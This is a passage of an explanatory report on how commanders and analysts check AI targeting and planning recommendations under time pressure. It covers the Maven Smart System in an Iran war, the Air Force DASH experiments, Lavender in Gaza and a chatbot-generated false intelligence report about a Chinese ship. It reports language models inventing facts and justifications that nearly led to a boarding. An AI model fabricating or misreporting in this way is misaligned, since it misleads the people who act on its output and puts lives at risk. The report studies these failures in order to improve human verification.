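# How commanders and soldiers check AI recommendations when time is short

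## What AI tells soldiers and commanders, and what checking it means

Armed forces have used decision-support systems since the 1970s. This software analyses information and offers a person a finding, a warning or a recommended action, but leaves the decision to that person. The early systems relied on complex decision trees, according to Wood, Robbins and colleagues' *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). Developers now train the software on large volumes of data. Image-recognition models pick out vehicles and buildings in drone and satellite pictures, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, draft reports and propose plans.

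Several armies have used such systems in war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to pool sensor data from the battlefield, that Israel has used Gospel and Lavender to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza, and that the United States has used the Maven Smart System extensively against Iran. The people who receive the output must decide whether to believe it, often quickly. How they can check it depends on the kind of output, because a box drawn around a truck and a ten-page plan go wrong in different ways.

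### Four kinds of output

The simplest output is an identified target. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how Maven's computer-vision models scan live drone or satellite video, label possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one on the user's screen. An analyst or system operator is the first to see the box, and confirms or corrects the label. They may have only seconds or minutes to do this before a moving vehicle disappears. The intelligence staff at US Central Command, which runs operations against Iran, keeps a database of thousands of potential targets, and strike orders are typically for two days ahead, according to a secondhand summary by the Ukrainian site Hvylya. There should therefore be hours or even days to check a fixed target such as a bunker, at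 least in theory.

A course of action is one possible plan for a mission, specifying which forces do what, where and when. Maven produces a small version when a user selects a target and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. Palantir, the company that builds Maven, showed a larger version in a 2023 demonstration of planned features. An analyst asked an AI assistant about conditions on the battlefield, received proposed courses of action, and moved parts of one forward from the same screen. Planning staff usually see such proposals first, and a commander chooses. They may have a few minutes if the target is about to move, or a day or more if the plan feeds into a later strike order.

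A Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* that Maven can also search large libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries of them. The analyst who asked for a summary can open the underlying reports, and often has some hours to do so before the next briefing. The commander who hears the summary there has minutes, and has probably read none of the reports.

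The fourth kind is a warning. MetaConstellation, another Palantir product, merges data from satellites, radars and ships' identification signals, and the company claims that it automatically notifies operators when the data match a rule they have set. A system operator or duty officer typically gets the alert, and the time available varies widely. A missile flying at 300 metres a second arrives 100 seconds after radar first detects it 30 kilometres away, whereas a staff may have days to debate signs that a neighbouring country is preparing for war. People also tend to assume that nothing is wrong when they get no warning.

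These times are rough, and public accounts contain little that would make them more precise. Officials prefer to describe how much faster the machine has become. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, DefenseScoop reported. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, called the time for human review "exceedingly small" in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), but gave no number. According to early reporting on Lavender, Israeli operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues judge that this was likely incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

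### The Maven Smart System in the Iran war

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google worked on the project at first but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over soon afterwards. The Maven Smart System, the platform that grew out of the project, puts many kinds of intelligence on one map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. From the map, a user can find a target, match a weapon to it, order the strike and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that staff used to do this across eight or nine systems, moving detections from one to another by hand.

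That saves a great deal of labour. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, recalled that analysts once spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Staff could in principle use the hours saved to check recommendations, but they could just as easily use them to work on more targets. A cell of 20 also has far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

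The scale of use in Iran was large. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, by the CSIS account. Stanley put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, which is about 340 a day. That fits a separate CSIS estimate, cited by Al-Monitor (2026), of 300 to 500 a day once the campaign had settled down. Spread evenly, 1,000 targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in 38 days is one roughly every four minutes. (Nobody should read those intervals as review times. Many teams work in parallel, and staff had presumably prepared many of the targets before the war.)

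Classified use of Maven also rose 89 percent from one month to the next, and daily use at one point reached about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. The number of users is less certain. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 in May 2025, and CSIS extrapolates to "roughly 80,000" using Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. They have not said how many of the 13,000 targets began as an AI recommendation, or how often a reviewer rejected one. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on Maven's performance. The public figures measure volume and are not evidence for or against Maven's accuracy. CSIS asserts that Maven can speed up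 targeting decisions without any loss of analytical rigour. It bases this on humans being able to validate the AI's labels, and gives no error rate.

The language model inside Maven is also due to change. Maven has used Anthropic's Claude, reportedly including during the Iran strikes. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over terms of use in early 2026, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months. CSIS found it unclear which model would replace it. Users who have learned where Claude tends to make mistakes cannot assume that its replacement will make mistakes in the same places.

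### How an output can be wrong

Some errors are in the data before any software processes it. A photograph may be years old. Outdated intelligence reportedly led to the US strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war. An enemy may have planted a decoy, or the sensors may have covered one valley but not the next. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, lists deception and uneven sensor coverage among the biases that can distort a system's output, and adds that commanders struggle to get accurate data even about their own forces.

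The software can also misread good data. Image-recognition models tend to fail in places that differ from those in their training images. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model trained to find flooded buildings in aerial images of Houston, which will not necessarily work in Germany or Russia. Operators can sometimes see that performance has dropped, but not always.

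Language models add a different problem because they can state things that appear in no source. A summary might place a battalion in a town that none of the reports mention. CSET warns that these models can also fabricate justifications. Asking a model to explain its answer is therefore an unreliable check, since the explanation may also be invented.

A plan can rest on correct facts and still ignore a constraint. Maven's public demonstrations show users comparing strike options by time to strike, distance and fuel. Suppose the best option on those measures crosses airspace that an ally closed that morning. If nobody has entered the closure into the system, users will see nothing odd on the screen.

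AI outputs can also serve the wrong goal. Feldstein argues that in the Iran campaign the US is using its targeting systems mainly to generate as many high-value military targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether more strikes bring victory any closer. Such a list could be poor advice even if every target on it were genuine.

Predictions must be treated separately because some questions have no answer yet. Probasco and colleagues compare "Where will the enemies move?" to asking what an opponent will play in rock, paper, scissors. A planner can test the assumptions behind such a forecast but cannot confirm beforehand that it is right.

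### Verification and approval

Verification here means a person's attempt to find out whether an AI output is right before relying on it. Approval is permission to go ahead. The two are easy to confuse because they can leave the same record. Suppose two analysts each confirm a yellow box labelled "missile launcher". The first looks up the date of the image and finds a second picture from another angle, while the second clicks because the boxes are usually right. Their confirmations look the same in the log, but only the first analyst had much chance of catching an error.

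This matters for how to read official assurances. A Defense Department official, in a statement to NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command. That settles who answers for a strike. It leaves open whether the person in the loop had the time and the information to disagree. (Engineers use "verification" in another sense, for testing hardware and software before anyone fields it. Such tests are necessary, but a system that passes them will still give a bad answer if someone feeds it an old photograph.)

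People can check an output in four main ways:

- They can examine the evidence, which means going back to the images, reports and dates behind the output.
- They can think through the consequences, imagining step by step what would happen if they followed the advice.
- They can try the advice out, for instance in a wargame or a computer simulation, before committing forces to it.
- They can compare it with an independent judgment, one that does not draw on the same data or reasoning.

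The word "independent" matters in the last of these, because two analysts who consult the same outdated database will agree and both be wrong.

### Trusting too much and trusting too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad guidance, for example by forwarding a target that the software has mislabelled. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a radar operator stops scanning and misses an aircraft that the software also missed. Omissions are harder to guard against because no recommendation appears on the screen to prompt a check.

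Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject algorithmic advice even when they should follow it. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken judgment.

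Following a wrong recommendation is a false acceptance, and refusing a right one is a false rejection. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means relying on a system as much as its accuracy in the present conditions warrants. Telling soldiers to be more sceptical will not achieve this by itself, because blanket suspicion reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Kahn and colleagues think that automation bias currently gets more attention than aversion because AI errors tend to look plausible, and experiments have measured how often people accept them. They think aversion could be just as harmful.

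### What the rules require

The best-known US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, which dates from 2012. The current public version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever they use force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* treats "appropriate" as a flexible term, so the directive sets no fixed amount of judgment.

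The directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so a platform like Maven, which advises the people who order strikes, would seem to fall outside it. Some members of Congress want to close that gap, though their proposals were still bills in mid-2026. A House committee's defence bill would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that influence planning, target development and recommendations to attack, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. The Senate's version would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without incorporating appropriate human judgment, but NOTUS notes that the text does not describe what that judgment would look like.

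The directive is under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, until early September. In late July Just Security, a law and policy journal, still described the update as pending. No revised text appears to be public as of early December, so the January 2023 version is still the one to use, though the Pentagon may have finished a revision without publishing it.

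The 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* addresses checking more directly. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand what the systems can and cannot do, judge their output in context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration is not legally binding. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, the latest count in Kahn and colleagues' May 2026 paper. Neither the declaration nor the directive sets a minimum time for reviewing a recommendation or lists what a reviewer must look at, so in practice commanders and their units have to work that out themselves.

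## Deciding how much checking the available time allows

People who receive an AI recommendation need to know how long they could spend checking it and whether the check would be worth the delay. They can work out the length of the check mostly by subtraction.

### The time budget

Staff start with the deadline for the action to take effect and subtract the time they need to issue and carry out the orders. The result is the latest time they can decide. They have until then to check the recommendation.

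In an invented example, software marks a missile launcher at 14:00 and the analysts expect its crew to drive away at 14:20. Passing the order to an aircraft takes 3 minutes, the flight to a firing position takes 9, and the weapon takes 1 to reach the ground. The commander therefore has to decide by 14:07, which leaves 7 minutes to check the recommendation. All of these figures are estimates, and an error in any of them can shorten the checking time by the same amount. If the crew leaves 5 minutes early, the commander has only 2 minutes to check.

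Checking can also continue after the order. The aircraft in this example does not release its weapon until 14:19, so an analyst who finds a newer picture at 14:15 can still stop the strike if someone can reach the pilot. A commander who can still cancel the order has up to 12 more minutes to check than the first calculation allowed.

Staff have hours to check a written plan. US Army headquarters follow the one-third/two-thirds rule, which reserves two-thirds of the planning time for subordinate units, as three brigade staff officers explain in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. If an operation is 72 hours away, a brigade has 24 hours to read the order it has received, check any AI output, and publish its own order. If the brigade takes longer, its battalions have less time to find mistakes in that order.

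### What a check is worth

A check is useful when it catches a bad recommendation. It does harm when it leads people to refuse a good one, or to act late. The net value of a check lasting a time t is

V(t) = p·d(t)·L − (1−p)·f(t)·G − c(t)

Here p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, d(t) is the chance that the check catches a wrong recommendation, and L is the loss from acting on a wrong one. In the middle term, f(t) is the chance that the check leads people to reject a right recommendation, and G is the value they lose by rejecting it. The loss from the delay is c(t). The formula assumes that people would follow an unchecked recommendation.

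Take p = 0.10, d = 0.6, L = 100, f = 0.05 and G = 20. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody measured them. The check saves 0.10 × 0.6 × 100 = 6 units on average by preventing false acceptances, and loses 0.90 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.9 through false rejections. Its net value is 5.1 − c, so it is worth making if the delay costs less than 5.1 units. The answer moves a long way when L and c change:

| Loss from acting on wrong advice (L) | Delay costs 1 | Delay costs 5 | Delay costs 20 |
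|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.3 | −5.3 | −20.3 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 0.1 | −14.9 |
| 1,000 | 58.1 | 54.1 | 39.1 |

In the top row, the check would make things worse on balance even if the delay did no harm, because refusing good advice is more harmful than following bad advice would be. A suggestion about which of two drones should take a second look at a road might belong there. A strike on a building where families may be sleeping belongs in the bottom row or well below it, where the check is worth making even when delay does serious harm.

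The value of a check also depends on how reliable the recommendations are. If only 1 in 100 is wrong and L stays at 100, the value falls to about −0.4 − c, and a routine check is not worth doing. If L rises to 1,000, the value returns to about 5 − c, so checking is still worthwhile when errors are rare but each one is terrible.

The formula also helps decide when to stop checking. Suppose a check catches 40 percent of errors in its first minute, 60 percent after 5 minutes and 70 percent after 30, while each minute of delay lowers the check's value by 0.2. With the other numbers as before, the values are 2.9, 4.1 and 0.1. The five-minute check is best because the next 25 minutes catch few further errors and add a long delay. But the loss from delay may not grow steadily. In the launcher example, it jumps once the available time runs out, because the target is gone.

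Staff will seldom know p, d or f precisely, and there is no agreed way to put L and G in the same units when one is a family's lives and the other is a launcher that gets away. The law also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military one. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides that duty into stages, from deciding who may lawfully be attacked to identifying and locating a particular person. The duty still applies when delay could have serious consequences, and sometimes the right decision is to let the target leave. The formula is most useful for deciding where to use spare minutes.

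### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), which produced some of the few public figures on how fast AI makes military plans and how many of those plans would work. After the first experiment, the Air Force claimed that AI made planning seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people made.

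DASH-2, held in the summer, covered "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. Developers from six companies and one military team watched battle-management crews do the job without machine help, then had two weeks to build tools for them. In the final demonstrations, the Air Force compared the speed, quantity and quality of crews' work with and without the tools.

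The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that AI software gave recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than crews working alone. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. According to the article, the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance", and in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

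Major General Robert Claude, who works on the Air Force's battle-management programme, was more guarded. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Claude said human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI produced ten in about eight seconds, roughly 400 times faster per plan. But Claude said the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as a sensor unsuited to the weather. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the relevant factors, and expected later versions to do better.

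Both statements can be true, because "on par" only compares the software with the crews, and people make bad plans too. If the crews had got 70 percent of their plans right, software with 70 percent validity would have matched them, and three plans in ten would still have failed. The Air Force's article gives no such figure for the crews in DASH-2. Even if the error rate stays the same, a tool that produces 30 times as many options also produces 30 times as many wrong ones.

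Someone then has to read the 6,000 solutions, which takes 100 person-hours at one minute each. Keeping up with an hour of one company's output would therefore take 100 people reading without a break, and a minute may well be too short to spot the kind of error Claude described.

No headquarters would do this. A crew would more sensibly check the top three options for each of the 20 problems, which is 60 plans, or five person-hours at five minutes each. That is manageable, but it leaves part of the checking to the software, whose ranking determines which 60 of the 6,000 plans anyone sees. Reviewing more options does not help much if the software left out something that affects all of them. A tool that ignores the weather, for example, could get it wrong in every one of the roughly 300 solutions that each problem had on average.

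DASH-3 followed in September with a harder task. Seven teams, again six from industry and one from the Air Force, worked with American, British and Canadian operators in a simulated coalition battle. They had to produce whole courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base or protecting a Navy vessel that was adrift. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that AI systems produced courses of action in under a minute, while people typically needed about 19 minutes. The best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for human plans.

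The comparison favoured the software in several ways, which weakens the argument it seems to make for checking less. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, explained them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave the operators unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most of the operators knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships and electronic warfare, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. They worked with unclassified stand-ins for the data they normally use. They had about 20 pages to read before the experiment, and under pressure they forgot or misremembered parts of them.

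The software received the same pages, but the company behind the 97 percent result had first cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its tool could process. A headquarters at war might not have anyone free to do that. The best of several tools achieved the 97 percent, which is weak evidence of how the average one performed. People supplied the effects of weather by hand because the simulation could not fully model them. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing an executable plan.

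Even so, DASH-3 shows that human review can't be assumed to improve a plan. With p = 0.03 and the other illustrative numbers unchanged, the check is worth only about 0.8 − c. If tired reviewers working outside their specialty wrongly reject 20 percent of good plans instead of 5, the value drops to about −2.1 − c. The operators' 48 percent score at planning doesn't show that they are poor checkers, because spotting a flaw in someone else's plan may be easier than writing a good one. The published results don't show how well they check, since neither official article reports how often operators accepted an invalid plan or refused a valid one.

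### Time that is short by nature and time that people make short

The organisers of DASH-3 deliberately kept the operators short of time. In war, time can run short because of physics or because someone has asked for a faster pace. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, call the first inherent scarcity and the second induced scarcity.

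Their example of inherent scarcity is nuclear early warning. A missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, and commanders cannot extend that time. Supporters of AI in warning systems argue that processing sensor data faster would leave leaders more of those minutes to think. Amoroso and colleagues doubt this because officers would have to spend time confirming what the AI had found. If AI detected a launch 4 minutes sooner than the existing system but its warning took 6 minutes longer to confirm, leaders would have 2 minutes less to think.

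Amoroso and colleagues give three reasons to expect extra checking. A system with an excellent test record can still raise a rare false alarm, and one may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Image-recognition systems sometimes make mistakes that no person would make. It is also often hard to find out why such a system reached its answer. These are good reasons, but officers have to confirm warnings from older systems too, so only the additional minutes count against AI, and the paper does not measure those. Because L is so large here, the formula implies that checking should continue until the available time is nearly gone. Crews cannot extend that time, so they have to decide beforehand which second sensor they will look at and who will call whom.

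A commander can remedy induced scarcity in other ways, by assigning more reviewers, accepting fewer targets or moving the deadline. To tell whether scarcity is natural or induced, the commander can ask what would happen if the decision took an hour longer. The scarcity is natural if a missile would land, and someone imposed it if the unit would miss its daily quota. Many cases are mixed, because a slower campaign can also give an enemy time to hide or recover. The commander still has a choice in those cases, and can estimate the drawback of delay and weigh it against L.

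### Lavender and the reported 20 seconds

The best-known example of imposed time pressure comes from Israel's bombing of Gaza in late 2023. About 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and was told that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Yedioth Ahronoth first published this exchange. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a fiercely critical commentary in the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine, Ben Daniel (2026) uses it to argue that political demand set the pace of the strikes. By day 35 the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day.

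Software helped to supply the targets. Gospel suggests buildings and other objects, and Lavender organises intelligence about people. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reports that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war told Abraham that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks and did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. One source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to confirm that it was a man. The officers knew that the system made what they regarded as errors in about 10 percent of cases.

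A twenty-second check of someone's sex would catch very few of those errors. Most of the people wrongly marked would presumably be men with a loose connection to a militant group, or none, so they would pass the check. In the formula, p was about 0.10 and d was close to zero. L was very high because, by Abraham's account, the army usually bombed the men at home at night with their families present.

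The officers may not have been short of time. One of them, quoted in The Guardian's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*, described spending 20 seconds on each target "at this stage" and doing "dozens of them every day". At that rate, sixty targets would take 20 minutes. Unless other duties filled the rest of the shift, this officer had time to check each target for longer. A team of 50 analysts working ten-hour days, a size chosen only for illustration, could have spent ten minutes on each of the 37,000 names in just over 12 days.

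Amoroso and colleagues also cite testimony from +972's reporting that points to pressure from above. An unnamed source in the targeting division compared the work to a factory and said superiors judged the team by how many targets it produced. An officer who rejects a doubtful name looks unproductive by that measure.

Part of the decision did have a deadline. According to Abraham, the army used another system, called Where's Daddy?, to detect when a marked man had entered his family's home, and he might leave again. But whether he belonged to Hamas did not depend on where he was that evening, so analysts could have checked his identity days earlier and kept the last minutes for confirming his location and who else was in the building.

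The Israeli military disputes most of this account. Its statement, IDF (2024), updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. According to the statement, being in the database is not enough to make someone a target. Under the procedure it describes, an analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

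*NAZA*, a documentary that Abraham co-directed, revived the dispute in September 2026. It draws on conversations with 24 unnamed military or intelligence sources, according to CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026). A military official, who had not seen the full film, told i24NEWS (*IDF*, 2026) that targeting has seven stages and that the people interviewed had served only in the first. In the official's account, a separate intelligence officer verifies the first analyst's material. Planners then choose the weapon and timing, lawyers review the plan, and a commander weighs the expected civilian harm. Someone checks again just before the strike, and a separate unit assesses the result afterwards. In its formal reply a week later, the military repeated the point about early stages and said that AI had never independently selected targets to strike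 (Ben Kimon, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, 2026).

If that description is accurate, 20 seconds was the length of one step rather than the total time between a name appearing and a bomb falling. Kahn and colleagues also think it likely incorrect that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. However, the military's statements describe the procedure without giving a time for any stage. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, observed that the army had not explicitly denied the 20-second figure for the analyst's review, and suggested that its spokesmen were describing how the process should work while the officers described how they used the tools.

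Elliott also tried to estimate the time available at a later stage, when lawyers review the targets. The air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. From a rough figure of 50 lawyers at the relevant command, Elliott guessed that perhaps 10 were reviewing targets at any moment, and thought it implausible that they could do so diligently. On these figures, an even split would give each lawyer about 17 minutes per target. That is little time to review a strike on a residential building, but it is about 50 times as long as 20 seconds.

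In a comment under the article, a former military lawyer named Cox objected that not every target file needs a lawyer, and that having one review each file is a best practice for when staffing permits. His point about the law is fair, but it also means that some targets may have had no legal review, and that how carefully anyone checked cannot be judged from the number of lawyers.

At least one officer has publicly described a first check that was too shallow to catch the errors that mattered, at a time when leaders were demanding more targets. Later stages may have caught some of those errors, particularly if the second intelligence officer looked at different data from the first. Outsiders cannot tell how many they caught without times or rejection rates for each stage.

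### When AI gives time back

In a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald republished, a former Israeli military leader said that image recognition in the army's tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. An army could spend part of the time saved on checking the software's recommendations. The best description of a unit doing something like this comes from the three officers who wrote for the Modern War Institute. They served on the staff of the 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana.

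Their brigade produced three complete operations orders in about 23 hours each, which met the one-third/two-thirds rule and was, they write, much faster than most brigade staffs manage in such exercises. AI tools pulled tasks, constraints and deadlines out of the division's order, and within an hour the brigade sent its battalions a first warning of what was coming. In the twelfth hour of planning, the lead plans officer stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for about 20 minutes while software transcribed it. Half an hour later, the staff had a draft order in the correct format. If the twelfth hour is counted from the start of the 23, they had about ten hours left to correct and improve the draft.

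The officers say they gained "cognitive time" to understand the problem and decide what risks to accept. They did not use AI for those decisions. People built the courses of action by hand, and nobody used AI to set the commander's intent or authorise fire. The executive officer did have an AI tool generate awkward questions and took them to a staff meeting. One was what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early.

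This division of labour made the draft easier to check, because the staff had just heard the plan from the person who devised it and could compare the two. In DASH-2, by contrast, a reviewer facing 300 unfamiliar solutions would have to reconstruct the reasoning behind each one. Reviewers probably catch more errors in the same ten minutes when they already know what the text should contain.

The section chiefs still found serious errors in the drafts, including wrong unit names, phase lines in the wrong order and control measures that did not exist in the original order. The officers write that the chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat AI output as already validated. But the three officers were judging a method they had introduced themselves, in an exercise with reliable connections and no comparison brigade. Their list of errors would also omit any that everyone missed.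 A staff with 23 hours has a much easier task than an analyst with 7 minutes, and the experiments on checking under time pressure, discussed later, are a better guide to the analyst's case.

At Fort Polk, some of the AI's time and distance calculations were off by 30 to 60 minutes. A staff that uses such a figure to work out when a battalion must start moving will also misjudge the deadline for its decision by up to an hour, and may think it has time for a check when it doesn't. Travel times should therefore be among the first things a staff checks, ideally using a map and asking someone who has driven the route.

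## Checking the evidence behind a recommendation

Most recommendations are harder to check than a travel time because they rest on many claims from different sources, and nobody has time to trace them all. A reviewer should start with the claims that would change the decision if they were false.

Suppose software recommends a strike on a warehouse because enemy troops store rockets in it. The decision depends on whether the rockets are there, whether this is the right building, and whether civilians use it. The output may also give the year the warehouse was built, but the reviewer can skip checking that because a mistake about it probably wouldn't change the decision.

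### Tracing a claim back to its source

The reviewer begins by opening the image or report behind each important claim and checking that it supports the claim, because language models sometimes cite a real document for something it does not contain. A claim without a source may still be true, but the reviewer should treat it as a guess.

Then the reviewer checks how old the evidence is by finding out when someone last observed the site or object, which may be years before the date on the record. If an officer re-approves a 2014 entry in 2025 without looking at new imagery, the database will show a recent date for evidence that is 11 years old. Some claims also become outdated faster than others. A warehouse stays in the same place for decades, but its contents can change overnight, and a truck's position may be wrong within minutes.

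The reviewer looks for a source the system did not use, such as a new drone picture, a commercial map or a patrol that passed the building last week. A second written report helps only if its author did not get the information from the first.

A reviewer should also look for evidence against the claim by asking what the place would look like if the claim were false. Trucks at the gate are almost as likely at a furniture business as at a rocket store. Suppose, using invented figures, that trucks visit 90 percent of rocket stores and 80 percent of ordinary warehouses. A reviewer who started at even odds should then move only to 53 percent after seeing one. If armed guards stand outside 60 percent of rocket stores and 5 percent of ordinary warehouses, seeing them raises the chance from 50 to 92 percent, and seeing none lowers it to 30 percent. The reviewer should therefore spend the time looking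 for guards.

Finally, the reviewer writes down what nobody could check, for example "contents last confirmed on 3 March, no view of the east side". This note has to stay attached to the recommendation, or the next person will probably assume that someone has checked everything.

The quickest steps come first in this order, so reviewers are most likely to complete them when only a minute is left. If the software links to its sources, a reviewer can open the one behind the most important claim and read its date. The reviewer can also say aloud, in one sentence, what remains unchecked. Consulting an outside source is realistic only if someone arranged it earlier, for instance by keeping a drone operator on the line. There is usually no time to search for contrary evidence, so units should do that in advance for anything that doesn't move, such as a building.

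### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the Iran war, an intelligence report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. This was wrong, and a chatbot had introduced the error. CNN revealed the episode in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), based on accounts from four people familiar with it.

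Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives the fullest retelling. An analyst at Special Operations Command had intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's manifest, which lists its cargo. The analyst entered this intelligence into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent out the report.

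That second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. The officers who received it evidently did not know its central claim came from a chatbot, since officials discovered this only later.

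By then the operation was far along. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account, in which two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of them and a third source said military planes were already in the air. Just before the planned operation, officials "dug deeper" into the report, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about war is one person's judgement, but a boarding would certainly have risked a clash with China.

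A shortage of time does not explain this case well. A cargo ship moves slowly and its load rarely changes between ports, so someone could probably have opened the manifest before the planes took off. Anyone could have seen the mistake if the manifest listed furniture, but the reader would have needed an engineer if it listed a pump or a special steel that has both civilian and nuclear uses.

*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, reports that CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying and did not specify where it was bound. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the error as a hallucination, meaning the chatbot made the conclusion up, but the published facts would fit a misreading of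 a real item equally well.

In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) points out that nobody has explained how the officials caught the error, which is a more important gap. A routine check may have caught it, though rather late, or one officer may have happened to ask a good question. The first would be much more reassuring. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before, and the network found no single military-wide standard for verifying AI-generated information.

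Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that poor intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of the data behind it.

The accounts from Ynet, AFP and two shipping sites all go back to CNN's four anonymous sources, so counting them as four confirmations of the story is a mistake. Headquarters make the same mistake when one intelligence report reaches them through several channels and they take it for several reports.

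### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. An Iranian governor cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said it struck at about 10:45 a.m., around an hour after the bombing began. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports at least 157 dead, including 120 schoolchildren. Iranian state media reported 182 dead.

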